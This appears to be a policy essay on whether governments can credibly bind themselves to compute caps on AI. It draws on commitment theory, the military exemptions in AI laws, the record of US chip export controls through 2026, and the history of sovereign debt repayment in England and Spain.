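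The people holding a government to a rule would also have to be able to act when it broke the rule. The Central Committee formally had the power to remove Joseph Stalin from his party post. But the police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members elected in 1934, as Nikita Khrushchev told the party in 1956.

### Devices for making a promise credible

A government that wants others to believe its promise can act in advance to change what it will later be able, or have reason, to do. Patell and Guest distinguish this from conveying information about what the government wants, which is all that some devices do.

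Suppose Norland would gain 20 by breaking its cap, compared with 0 for obeying. The table compares five devices, again with illustrative numbers.

| Device | If Norland obeys | If Norland breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| Tying hands, with a penalty of 30 | 0 | −10 |
| A sunk cost of 15 | −15 | 5 |
| A hostage worth 30 | 0 | −10 |
| Delegation | Another body decides | Another body decides |
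| Removing the option | 0 | Not possible |

Tying hands means arranging in advance to suffer a penalty only if you break your word. The usual example is a public promise that would embarrass a leader who broke it. Patell and Guest doubt that embarrassment would be enough to restrain a country with overwhelming power. They point out that American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. A promise to the voters themselves might be more binding.

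A sunk cost is one that the government pays now and cannot recover. Norland might scrap 15 units' worth of military chips to show that it is serious, but it would still be 20 units better off breaking the cap than obeying it, so its later choice doesn't change. Others can only use the sacrifice to judge Norland's intentions, and here it is weak evidence, because a government planning to cheat would also scrap the chips and still come out 5 units ahead. To be convincing, the sacrifice would have to be larger than what a cheat could hope to gain, and Patell and Guest fear that for very powerful AI no sacrifice a government could bear would be large enough. Some costly actions do change later incentives. Patell and Guest give the example of mobilising troops, which shows resolve and also makes a country better prepared to fight.

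A hostage is something valuable that the other side holds and can destroy or keep if the giver breaks its promise. Schelling discussed the ancient practice of exchanging hostages to enforce agreements between enemies. The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business contracts in *Credible Commitments* (1983), and pointed out that the best hostage matters a great deal to the giver and little to the holder. Otherwise the holder may invent a breach to keep it. Norland could store some of its chips in a rival's territory, but the rival might want them for itself. Handing over chips that only Norland could unlock would be safer.

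A hostage has the same effect on Norland's payoffs as a public promise with the same penalty, but whoever holds the hostage can carry out the punishment alone. Norland loses 30 for breaking a promise only if many people react, and each of them may leave that to the others.

Delegation gives the decision to a body that the government cannot easily instruct or dismiss. If Norland let an independent commission decide on exemptions from its cap, the commission might see no benefit in granting them. The government would still be tempted to grant exemptions, but it would first have to overrule or replace the commissioners. Delegation therefore protects the cap only to the extent that something else keeps the government from overruling or replacing them.

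Finally, a government can make the breach impossible, or very difficult. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Schelling's classic illustration is an army that burns the bridge behind it so that it cannot retreat. Foreclosure is the only device in the table that still works when the gain from a breach is enormous, so it is the most promising answer to a shift in power. It is also the hardest to arrange, because a state that can remove an option can often restore it. Others therefore need to know how long restoring it would take and whether they would notice.

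### Does the law do any of the work?

Governments usually make these arrangements by law, and legal scholars disagree about whether the law restrains them. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that legal limits on the American president have become weak. Congress cannot keep up with events, so it hands over broad powers, and judges are reluctant to second-guess a president in an emergency. In their view, presidents hold back because they need public support and want to win elections. A distrusted president may even accept limits voluntarily, for example by appointing political opponents or an independent commission, because trust makes it easier to govern. Myerson's ruler similarly sets up a court to attract captains.

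Daryl Levinson, also an American law professor, starts from the same doubt. James Madison called written limits on power "parchment barriers", and Levinson asks why powerful people would ever respect them. Courts and the separation of powers don't settle the question, because someone would still have to explain why powerful people respect those institutions.

His answer has two main parts. First, much of a constitution coordinates people who may prefer different rules but would rather share one than fight over every decision. Second, people invest in the institutions they have. Politicians build careers in a legislature and parties learn to win under its voting rules, so even those who dislike the system would lose something if it changed.

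Such investments can work against restraint as well as for it. After ten years of Norland's cap, inspectors would have careers in enforcing it, and some firms would have specialised in making small models work well. Other firms might have built oversized data centres, hoping the cap would end. Whether the cap became harder or easier to abandon would depend on which side had invested more, and that depends partly on what each side expected at the start.

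Both views can be tested against cases in which a leader broke a clear rule with a majority behind him. In 1890 Thomas Reed, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, faced opponents who sat in the chamber but refused to answer the roll call, so that too few members would count as present for a vote. Reed counted them anyway, and refused to let members speak if he thought they only wanted to cause delay. *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* treats this and a similar case involving Henry Brand, a Speaker of the British House of Commons, as deliberate rule-breaking. Neither man suffered for it, because legislative majorities supported them.

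These cases support Posner and Vermeule, but only up to a point. The majority that backed Reed was also the body that could have punished him, so nothing else protected the rule. But voters can object to an unlawful training run only if they know that it happened and that it was unlawful. A law that forces the army to disclose its training runs could therefore restrain a government even if no judge would ever enforce the limit, because it would give the government's opponents evidence and a clear rule to cite. Levinson is more persuasive here, since the public's tolerance depends partly on what the rules have led it to expect. However, the disclosure law, like the cap, can't restrain ministers who can ignore it without losing support.

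### Three tests for a binding rule

According to the theory, whether a particular rule can bind a particular government depends on whether others can see a breach, who could punish it, and whether the government can remove whoever could punish it.

The people who would have to respond to a breach need to see it while they can still act, but they may not need direct proof. Myerson notes that when one courtier unexpectedly fails to appear, the others may guess that the ruler has cheated him. Similarly, if a government suddenly turned inspectors away from a data centre, its rivals would learn a good deal about what was inside.

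Punishers need both the means and a reason to use them. Weingast's group A could join B and bring down the ruler, but it does better by staying out. In 88 BC the Roman Senate had a reason to stop the general Sulla, with whom it was in conflict over a war in the east, but it had no army to stop him when he marched his legions on Rome. If a government breaches a compute cap, a rival state may have a strong reason to punish it but few means short of war, while a domestic court may have the legal power to act but no wish to use it.

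A rule is weakest when the government can get rid of whoever would punish it for breaking the rule. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, a teaching page from the Hoover Institution, summarises an argument by Weingast and the economist Douglass North that the same rule has very different effects depending on whether the sovereign can easily revise it. A government can usually escape a regulator without abolishing it, by leaving posts empty, appointing friends, cutting the budget or moving the sensitive work to an agency outside the regulator's remit. It might also become so powerful that the threat of punishment no longer matters.

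A careful government that planned to break a rule would first remove whoever could punish it. A compute agreement could therefore treat interference with inspectors as itself a breach, with the same penalties as a forbidden training run. If rivals waited for proof of the training run, the inspectors who could have provided it might already be gone.

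## Do today's compute rules bind the governments that run them?

Hardly any compute rule now in force requires a government to restrain itself. The rules apply to companies, and those that might also have covered the armed forces or the intelligence services usually include a security exemption. Governments have promised more about enforcing their rules on others. The United States has controlled exports of AI chips since 2022, but it has tightened, loosened and rewritten the controls so often that they are hard to rely on.

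### How the laws treat a state's own models

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known compute threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Unless the provider rebuts the presumption, it must test the model for large-scale risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

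A state body can be a provider, because the Act's definition includes any "public authority, agency or other body". If Norland belonged to the EU and its education ministry released a large language model for schools, the ministry would have the same duties as OpenAI.

The EU AI Act would not bind Norland's army. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so a contractor that builds such a system is exempt too. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption somewhat. According to the Act's preamble, the rules apply to a military system if somebody uses it for civilian purposes or police work, even temporarily.

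The military exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products, while the presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the trained models inside them. An army would rarely need an exemption for a model, because the duties begin only when a provider puts the model on the market. It could train a model with six times the threshold compute and keep it at a classified site without having to report it.

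Outsiders would find it hard to challenge a government's claim that a project was for national security, which the EU's treaties make the sole responsibility of each member state. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. But that case was about orders requiring telephone companies to hand over data, and Article 2(3) of the AI Act seems to prevent a similar challenge over AI because it also exempts private firms that do security work. Even where the exemption doesn't apply, public bodies may face lighter penalties than companies, because Article 99 lets each member state decide how far regulators can fine them.

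The lapsed American reporting rule, with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. It covered developers of large models and owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

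Section 4.8 of the executive order dealt separately with AI in a "national security system", the legal term for computers that run military and intelligence operations. It asked officials to draft a memorandum, which Biden signed in October 2024. The accompanying framework prohibited some uses, such as removing human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess the risks of others. It set no ceiling on compute, and senior officials could waive some safeguards. The order also ended with the customary declaration that it created no "right or benefit" enforceable against the United States, so nobody could have sued the government for ignoring it.

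The government therefore received reports on companies' largest training runs without having to tell anyone about its own.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. That includes OpenAI but not an army, because an army has no revenue. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. California could not have gone much further, because US states have no power to regulate the federal armed forces.

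China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures that took effect in August 2023, contain no compute threshold. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Its list does not mention the army or the ministries, but a model that the army trained for its own use would also fall outside the measures because it would not be offered to the public.

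These governments never promised to obey the rules, so they haven't broken a promise. The rules don't limit anyone's training runs, and the exemptions have ordinary reasons. An intelligence agency, for example, can't reasonably be expected to publish a safety report on its codebreaking model. But these texts give a rival no evidence that states would accept a compute limit on their own armies. A cap that covered everyone would have to leave out the exemptions that legislators now routinely include.

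### Would the 2026 proposals go further?

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress at the start of December 2026, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would give the government power to block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the oldest bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July with Democratic support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes that version as uniform national standards, meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws, with duties that depended on a developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it. Her version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards, and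 Obernolte has not formally joined it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have circulated a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing a model. Compute is the most obvious input, so an official could use this power to impose something close to a compute cap.

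As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three bills regulate companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise duties for "frontier labs" and argue that no industry should police itself. They don't mention models that the government trains for itself. Under the MONITOR Act, the duty to seek approval arises when a model is released, and an army would never release a secret model.

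The SAFE AI Act comes closer to binding the government, because it covers internal use. If a contractor trained a model for the army in its own offices, a government evaluator might be on site. But that evaluator would report to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the same president as the army, so the evaluator could do little more than object if the president wanted the model.

The draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency stop orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Unfinished bills also expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress under Democratic control.

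President Trump has preferred agreements with the companies. On 29 September 2026 he and six AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that the signatories left room for Congress to put the accord into law later.

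All these duties fall on the companies. The president also signed the accord, but as reported it put no duty on the state. The White House has used the accord to press the companies harder. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The companies may find it difficult to refuse. But the deadline depends on the president's wishes, and nobody outside the White House could stop the president from dropping it.

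Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants legislation. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as banking regulators sometimes station supervisors inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

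In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into five principles for a law. One is a set of speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help.

In Amodei's plan, companies slow down, while the state writes and enforces the rules, negotiates with China, and keeps its export controls in place. Evaluators could in principle also work in a military laboratory, but the government would have to let them in, and the Pentagon has already refused to let Anthropic restrict military uses of its models by contract.

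Amodei's domestic speed limits nevertheless depend on Washington's promise to keep enforcing its chip controls on China. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that if full recursive self-improvement is as powerful and dangerous as Anthropic believes, the United States can safely slow its own companies only if it slows China's too.

### Four years of chip controls

Export controls restrict foreign buyers, so they mainly test whether a government will keep enforcing its rules as promised. The American controls also include an exception for shipments made by or for US agencies.

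The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, measures a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP. This is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, the TPP is

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The first rules, in October 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but had slower connections. A year later the bureau dropped the connection test, which stopped sales of the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400.

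| Date | What the US government did | Fastest of these Nvidia chips open to Chinese buyers | TPP |
|---|---|---|---:|
| October 2022 | Introduced the controls | H800 | 15,800 |
| October 2023 | Closed the gap that let the H800 through | H20 | 2,400 |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | None | – |
| August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 for a share of revenue | H20 | 2,400 |
| January 2026 | Opened the way to H200 licences | H200 | 15,800 |

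By this measure, the controls are back where they started, at more than three times the 2022 threshold. But the comparison overstates China's position, because the H800 was nearly as good as anything Nvidia sold in 2023, while Nvidia's newest chips in 2026 were much better than the H200.

The revenue shares were new. In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales to China. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. For the H200 the government settled on an import tariff, which it collects when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

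A government that earns money from each exemption has a reason to grant more of them. In the formula for when obeying is worthwhile, the revenue share increases g, the gain from relaxing the rule. The sum alone was probably too small to sway a government of that size, but it gave supporters of the sales a new argument.

A much broader rule, the "diffusion rule", never applied. The bureau published it five days before Biden left office in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips across the world, with different terms for different tiers of countries. It would also have controlled exports of some models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In May 2025, after industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

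The rule nonetheless remained in the regulations until November 2026. The American law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that companies spent those eighteen months unsure which parts were still valid. Norland's ministers did something similar when they halved the number of inspectors but left the cap unchanged.

The controls also had a large gap, because they stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but let them rent the same chips in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency had begun to map this legal trade after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it. Smuggling added to the supply. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts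 of power. At the 1.25 kilowatts per chip implied by Amazon's cluster, that is enough for 1.2 million H100s, or sixty such clusters.

The Megaspeed case suggests that weak enforcement was sometimes a choice. The Commerce Department was investigating this Singapore company on suspicion of supplying American compute to Chinese customers. According to reports summarised by Rhodium Group, the department paused the inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. It then delayed for months before putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing for the listing. Foreign organisations on that list need a licence to receive American goods. The department listed Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on 23 November 2026, after the delay had become public.

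The order of events does not prove that Nvidia's lawyer caused the pause. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told Congress in December that he had not known chips were reaching China through Megaspeed.

By then the government had also closed much of the rental gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely smuggling routes. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files reports. The same document formally repeals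 the diffusion rule, which the bureau says "has never been enforced".

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant volume at a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. Those chips would need just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of their top speed, so the limit is fairly strict for a company that wants to train a frontier model at one site. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so a company could not avoid the limit by splitting the chips between linked sites.

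In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security told the press that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. If the bureau had been slow to act on Megaspeed, their involvement was an improvement. But it also showed how little independence the bureau has. Different advisers could take over the drafting next year and loosen the controls just as quickly.

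### How easily other rules have changed

President Trump needed nobody's consent to revoke Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The EU's legislators moved more slowly. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to begin in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments both had to approve. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

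Several veto players therefore made the law harder to change, but they didn't prevent the change once they all wanted it. A company that had spent money to comply on time was worse off than one that had bet on a delay. The amendment did not postpone the separate duties for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which had applied since August 2025.

### Did Washington break a commitment, or use a tool?

Critics can read the American record as proof that chip controls do not bind the government that runs them. Officials justified the controls on national security grounds, then allowed H200 sales to China in return for 25% of the price, paid to the US Treasury. That payment does not reduce any help the chips could give the Chinese army. The November rule warns that advanced chips can help foreign governments develop weapons and carry out cyber-espionage, but it leaves the H200 policy in place.

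On the other reading, the reversals broke no commitment because the government had never made one. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 to give the executive flexible powers. The executive decides which goods need a licence and who gets one, and the statute shields most of these decisions from the courts. Governments routinely bargain with such powers. When H20 sales resumed in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked them to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American factories needed. Despite the reversals, Morrison Foerster also sees a clear trend of the bureau expanding the controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

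The second reading explains the H20 and H200 decisions better. The US government had not said it would always refuse licences, and its licensing power allowed it to approve them. This reading explains Megaspeed less well. If the reports are accurate, officials held back from acting on suspected evasion of their own rules. That is hard to describe as bargaining with China, because nobody has identified anything the United States got in return. Nor does this reading excuse the eighteen months in which the government left the diffusion rule on the books and told companies to disregard it.

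Both readings suggest that anyone planning around the controls should not count on them, but they have different implications for a stricter rule. If Washington tried to bind itself and failed, a new compute cap would probably fail too. If it deliberately kept its freedom, the record is little guide to how a rule designed to remove that freedom would fare, because the United States has not yet tried one for compute. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 is also weak evidence about such a rule, because executive orders are among the easiest rules to undo.

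The controls also differ from a shared cap in who retaliates. If Norland breaks a cap that its rivals are keeping, they punish it. China, the main rival of the United States, welcomes looser US export controls and may retaliate against tighter ones, for instance by holding back rare earths. Foreign pressure therefore weakens the promise to keep enforcing. Members of Congress can press for enforcement through hearings and new laws, and Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation. One pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over rented compute. This would make the November rule easier to enforce, but it would not force a reluctant government to enforce it.

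The next test comes in February 2027. Data centres that were already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. Like the houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain, these data centres already exist, and their owners and host countries will lose money if the bureau refuses the licences. The bureau has promised to judge each application separately, so it could leave the rule unchanged and still let most of the trade continue.

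### What a change of course would do to the compute gap

Rhodium Group has estimated how much the gap between US and Chinese AI compute depends on whether Washington keeps enforcing its compute restrictions. It compares all AI compute installed in the United States with all compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In the first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large US cloud providers. The American lead peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and then shrinks. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences, which widens the 2027 gap from sixfold to twelvefold. The outcome in 2030 also depends on how many advanced chips China can make.

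| US approach | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if China's chip production stays weak | Lead in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transactional | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

Strict enforcement more than triples the American lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production stays weak, but raises it by only about two-thirds if production grows strongly. Enforcement looks worthwhile in either case, but only if it does not itself cause the stronger growth. Huang and others who want looser controls say that it would, because strict controls give China more reason to build its own chip industry. In the extreme version of their argument, Chinese production stays weak under the transactional approach and grows strongly under strict enforcement. The American lead is 5 times either way, so strict enforcement would have gained nothing by 2030.

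China was already trying to become self-sufficient while it could still buy the H20, so the extreme version is hard to believe. Both camps also have money at stake. Nvidia earns more if China buys its chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese models trained on them. Even if strict controls help Chinese manufacturers in the long run, someone who expects the decisive period in AI to come soon may care more about the 12-fold lead in 2027.

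Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely commit to neither approach. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of White House advisers to keep policy somewhere in between, while Beijing continues to work towards self-sufficiency. China would then have every reason to prepare for strict controls, and sporadic US enforcement would give it time to do so. In the worst case, that could leave the United States with a threefold lead, the lowest figure in the table.

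## What made governments repay their debts?

A government runs the courts in which its lenders would have to sue it. Lenders have faced this problem for centuries, so public debt is one of the oldest tests of whether a powerful state can bind itself. The evidence is also unusually good, because lenders who doubt a government's promise charge higher interest or refuse to lend.

### The king's bankers

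In the 1660s Charles II of England spent more than Parliament would grant him in taxes, and borrowed the rest from London's goldsmith bankers. They earned 8 to 10% a year or more and were to be repaid first from his future revenue. In late 1671 he wanted money for a fleet to attack the Dutch, and the bankers refused to lend it. On 2 January 1672 he suspended payment on about £1.2 million of debt, roughly a year's ordinary revenue, and spent the money on ships. Historians call this the Stop of the Exchequer, after the office that handled royal money.

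Palgrave's *Exploring Economic History* describes the default as revenge for the bankers' refusal to lend. British History Online's *Introduction* to the Treasury's records treats it as inevitable, because the Crown had spent about £20.2 million since 1660 and taken in £18.1 million, including loans. Either way, the bankers had already carried out their main threat by refusing to lend, so the king had little more credit to lose by defaulting.

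Charles II kept paying loans secured on taxes that Parliament had voted, and British History Online's *Introduction (continued)* lists repayments to private lenders outside banking. But he stopped repaying the bankers, and several went bankrupt. He promised them 6% interest but paid none until 1675. Between 1685 and 1688 his brother, James II, paid about a fifth of what fell due.

### What Parliament changed after 1688

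In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, James II's opponents drove him out and Parliament gave the throne to William III and Mary II. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) made this the standard example of a government that bound itself. Earlier kings had been unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 for one year, paid the interest once, and then made the lenders renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628. Kings also dismissed judges who ruled against them.

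After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament earmarked new taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 it let a group of lenders incorporate as the Bank of England, which managed the government's loans and could withhold funds if the government stopped paying interest. North and Weingast think the Crown had its own reasons to keep to the settlement. Parliamentary forces had already removed two kings, so the next one had to take the threat of removal seriously. Parliament also granted enough tax to pay for William's war against France, which gave him less reason to break the settlement.

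Lenders responded by lending far more. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. The government paid 14% interest on its first large long-term loan in 1693, 6–8% at the end of the decade, and 3% in the 1730s.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, answers yes but credits a different mechanism. James II had received most of his revenue for life. Parliament gave William the customs duties for six months, then for another six months, then for a year, so he always had to come back. Cox measures the strength of this threat as

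T / (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ total annual revenue

where T is the revenue that Parliament could end, n is the number of years before it could do so, and r is the rate at which the king discounts the future. With r at 10%, William stood to lose about £2.2 million of his £2.9 million within a year, which gives 69%. For James the figure was 7%.

Cox also doubts that Parliament could veto a default. If the earmarked taxes fell short, the lenders would lose money unless Crown and Parliament agreed on new taxes, so either side could cause a default by doing nothing. Parliament could, however, veto new borrowing.

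The treatment of Charles II's bankers suggests that the settlement protected some creditors much better than others. The new Parliament used the revenue that had paid their interest for its own war debts, and their payments stopped. The bankers sued, and in 1700 the House of Lords found in their favour, but the Commons then assigned the money to other spending. A law of 1701 gave them 3% interest from 1705 and nothing for the years of missed payments. Independent judges could not make Parliament pay an old king's debts, though Parliament took more care over loans it had authorised itself, from people it expected to need again.

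### How quickly did lenders trust the new rules?

Sussman and Yafeh (2006) report in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars. These rates rose and fell with Dutch rates, and Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European states that protected property less well. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

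Cox replies that interest rates are a poor measure of trust. A lender who distrusts a king is safer lending him less, for a shorter time, than charging him 30%, because a heavier interest bill makes default more tempting. The English Crown had no long-term funded debt before 1693 and had £29.6 million of it by 1715. In Sussman and Yafeh's own figures, the cost of this debt fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699.

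Both findings can be right. Lenders trusted the new regime enough to lend it much more, but for a generation they also wanted compensation for the risk. States that distrust each other could copy these lenders by starting with short, limited compute agreements and extending them as trust grows. But British lenders' trust took forty years to grow, and AI could change the balance of power much sooner.

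### Creditors in Parliament

North and Weingast say that Parliament protected lenders because it represented people with wealth. But most of its members were landowners, who paid the land tax that serviced the debt and could have cut that tax by defaulting. *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (Stasavage 2002) attributes their restraint to party politics. Financiers made up only about a seventh of the House of Commons, but they belonged to the Whig party, whose landowners wanted the financiers' votes on religion, foreign policy and the royal succession. In return, Whig landowners voted to repay the debt and even to raise the tax on their own land. Party leaders met often, chose candidates, and could drop members who voted the wrong way.

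If Stasavage is right, lenders should have worried whenever the Whigs lost power. In 1710 the rival Tories took over the ministry and then won a landslide in the Commons. Bank of England stock fell 20% between July and early November, and the government had to pay more for its long-term loans. The next year it offered holders of its short-term navy debts no repayment except shares in a new South Sea Company. Parliament had as many checks on the Crown in 1711 as in 1709, but different people controlled them.

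Stasavage also compares interest rates from 1690 to 1730 with the number of houses of Parliament the Whigs controlled. Each house they controlled was associated with a rate about one percentage point lower, after adjusting for inflation, the amount borrowed and the passage of time. He had only 31 observations, and the long Whig dominance after 1715 coincided with peace, which also lowers rates. The fall in the Bank of England's shares in 1710 is better evidence, because Britain had been at war since 1702, so the outbreak of war cannot explain it.

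In France, by contrast, reformers proposed in 1715 calling the Estates-General, a national assembly, so that it could repudiate the royal debt. Creditors were poorly represented in the assembly, so adding it as a veto player would have made default easier to justify. Similarly, requiring Norland's parliament to approve any exemption from the compute cap would protect the cap only while enough members supported the cap.

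### Why repay foreigners?

Foreign lenders cannot vote, but *Debt with Potential Repudiation* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) explains why a country might repay them anyway. In its model, a country's income rises and falls, and it borrows to get through the bad years. If it defaults, nobody lends to it again, so it repays as long as future access to credit is worth more to it than the money it would keep by defaulting. Lenders can work this out too, so they don't lend beyond the point at which the country would be better off defaulting.

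In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1988) argued that the threat of being refused future loans can't make a government repay if it can save abroad after defaulting. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and lenders never let a country's debt exceed 100. The country waits until it owes 100, then defaults. From then on, it puts money in a foreign bank whenever it would have reduced its debt, and takes money out whenever it would have borrowed.

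| | If it keeps its promise | If it defaults and saves |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Owes 100 | Owes nothing, has no savings |
| Good harvest | Pays 45 and still owes 60 | Deposits 40 |
| Bad harvest | Borrows 37 and owes 100 again | Withdraws 42 |

The defaulter has 5 more to spend in both the good year and the bad year, because it no longer pays 5 in yearly interest on the 100 it owed. The same is true in every later year, because its savings always equal 100 minus the debt it would otherwise have had. Those savings can never fall below zero, since the debt would never have exceeded 100.

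Lenders who foresee this will not let the debt reach 100. But if they stop at 80, the country will default at 80 and gain 4 a year, and the same reasoning applies to any limit above zero. Bulow and Rogoff extend the argument to loans whose repayments vary with the harvest. The defaulter then needs an insurance contract that it pays for in advance, instead of a simple deposit. They conclude that foreigners will lend to a poor country only if they can impose legal or other direct sanctions for default.

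The argument requires someone abroad who will accept the defaulter's deposits and repay them. If the old creditors could seize the deposits, or persuade every other bank to refuse them, exclusion would hurt the defaulter again. Many governments that default are also too short of money to deposit anything. The result is best read as a warning that cutting a state off has little effect when it can store what it needs or get it from someone else.

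Seizing property is usually a weak substitute. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, also by Bulow and Rogoff, points out that for most poor countries, the assets that creditors could seize abroad are trivial compared with the debt. That leaves reputation and sanctions as the main reasons to repay.

### Does a bad reputation stop a king from borrowing?

Philip II of Spain defaulted four times between 1557 and 1596, yet bankers kept lending to him. In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2014), the historian Mauricio Drelichman and the economist Hans-Joachim Voth reconstructed his short-term loans from the surviving contracts and worked out what each banking family had earned. Most families made money despite the defaults, because the interest in good years more than covered their losses.

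A group of Genoese families provided most of this credit. They often lent together and owed each other money, so a family that lent to the king during a default risked losing the money the others held for it. After the default of 1575, Philip could not easily find another group able to lend on that scale and move the money to his army in the Netherlands. The unpaid troops mutinied and sacked Antwerp in 1576. Philip settled with the Genoese the following year. They accepted a substantial loss and resumed lending.

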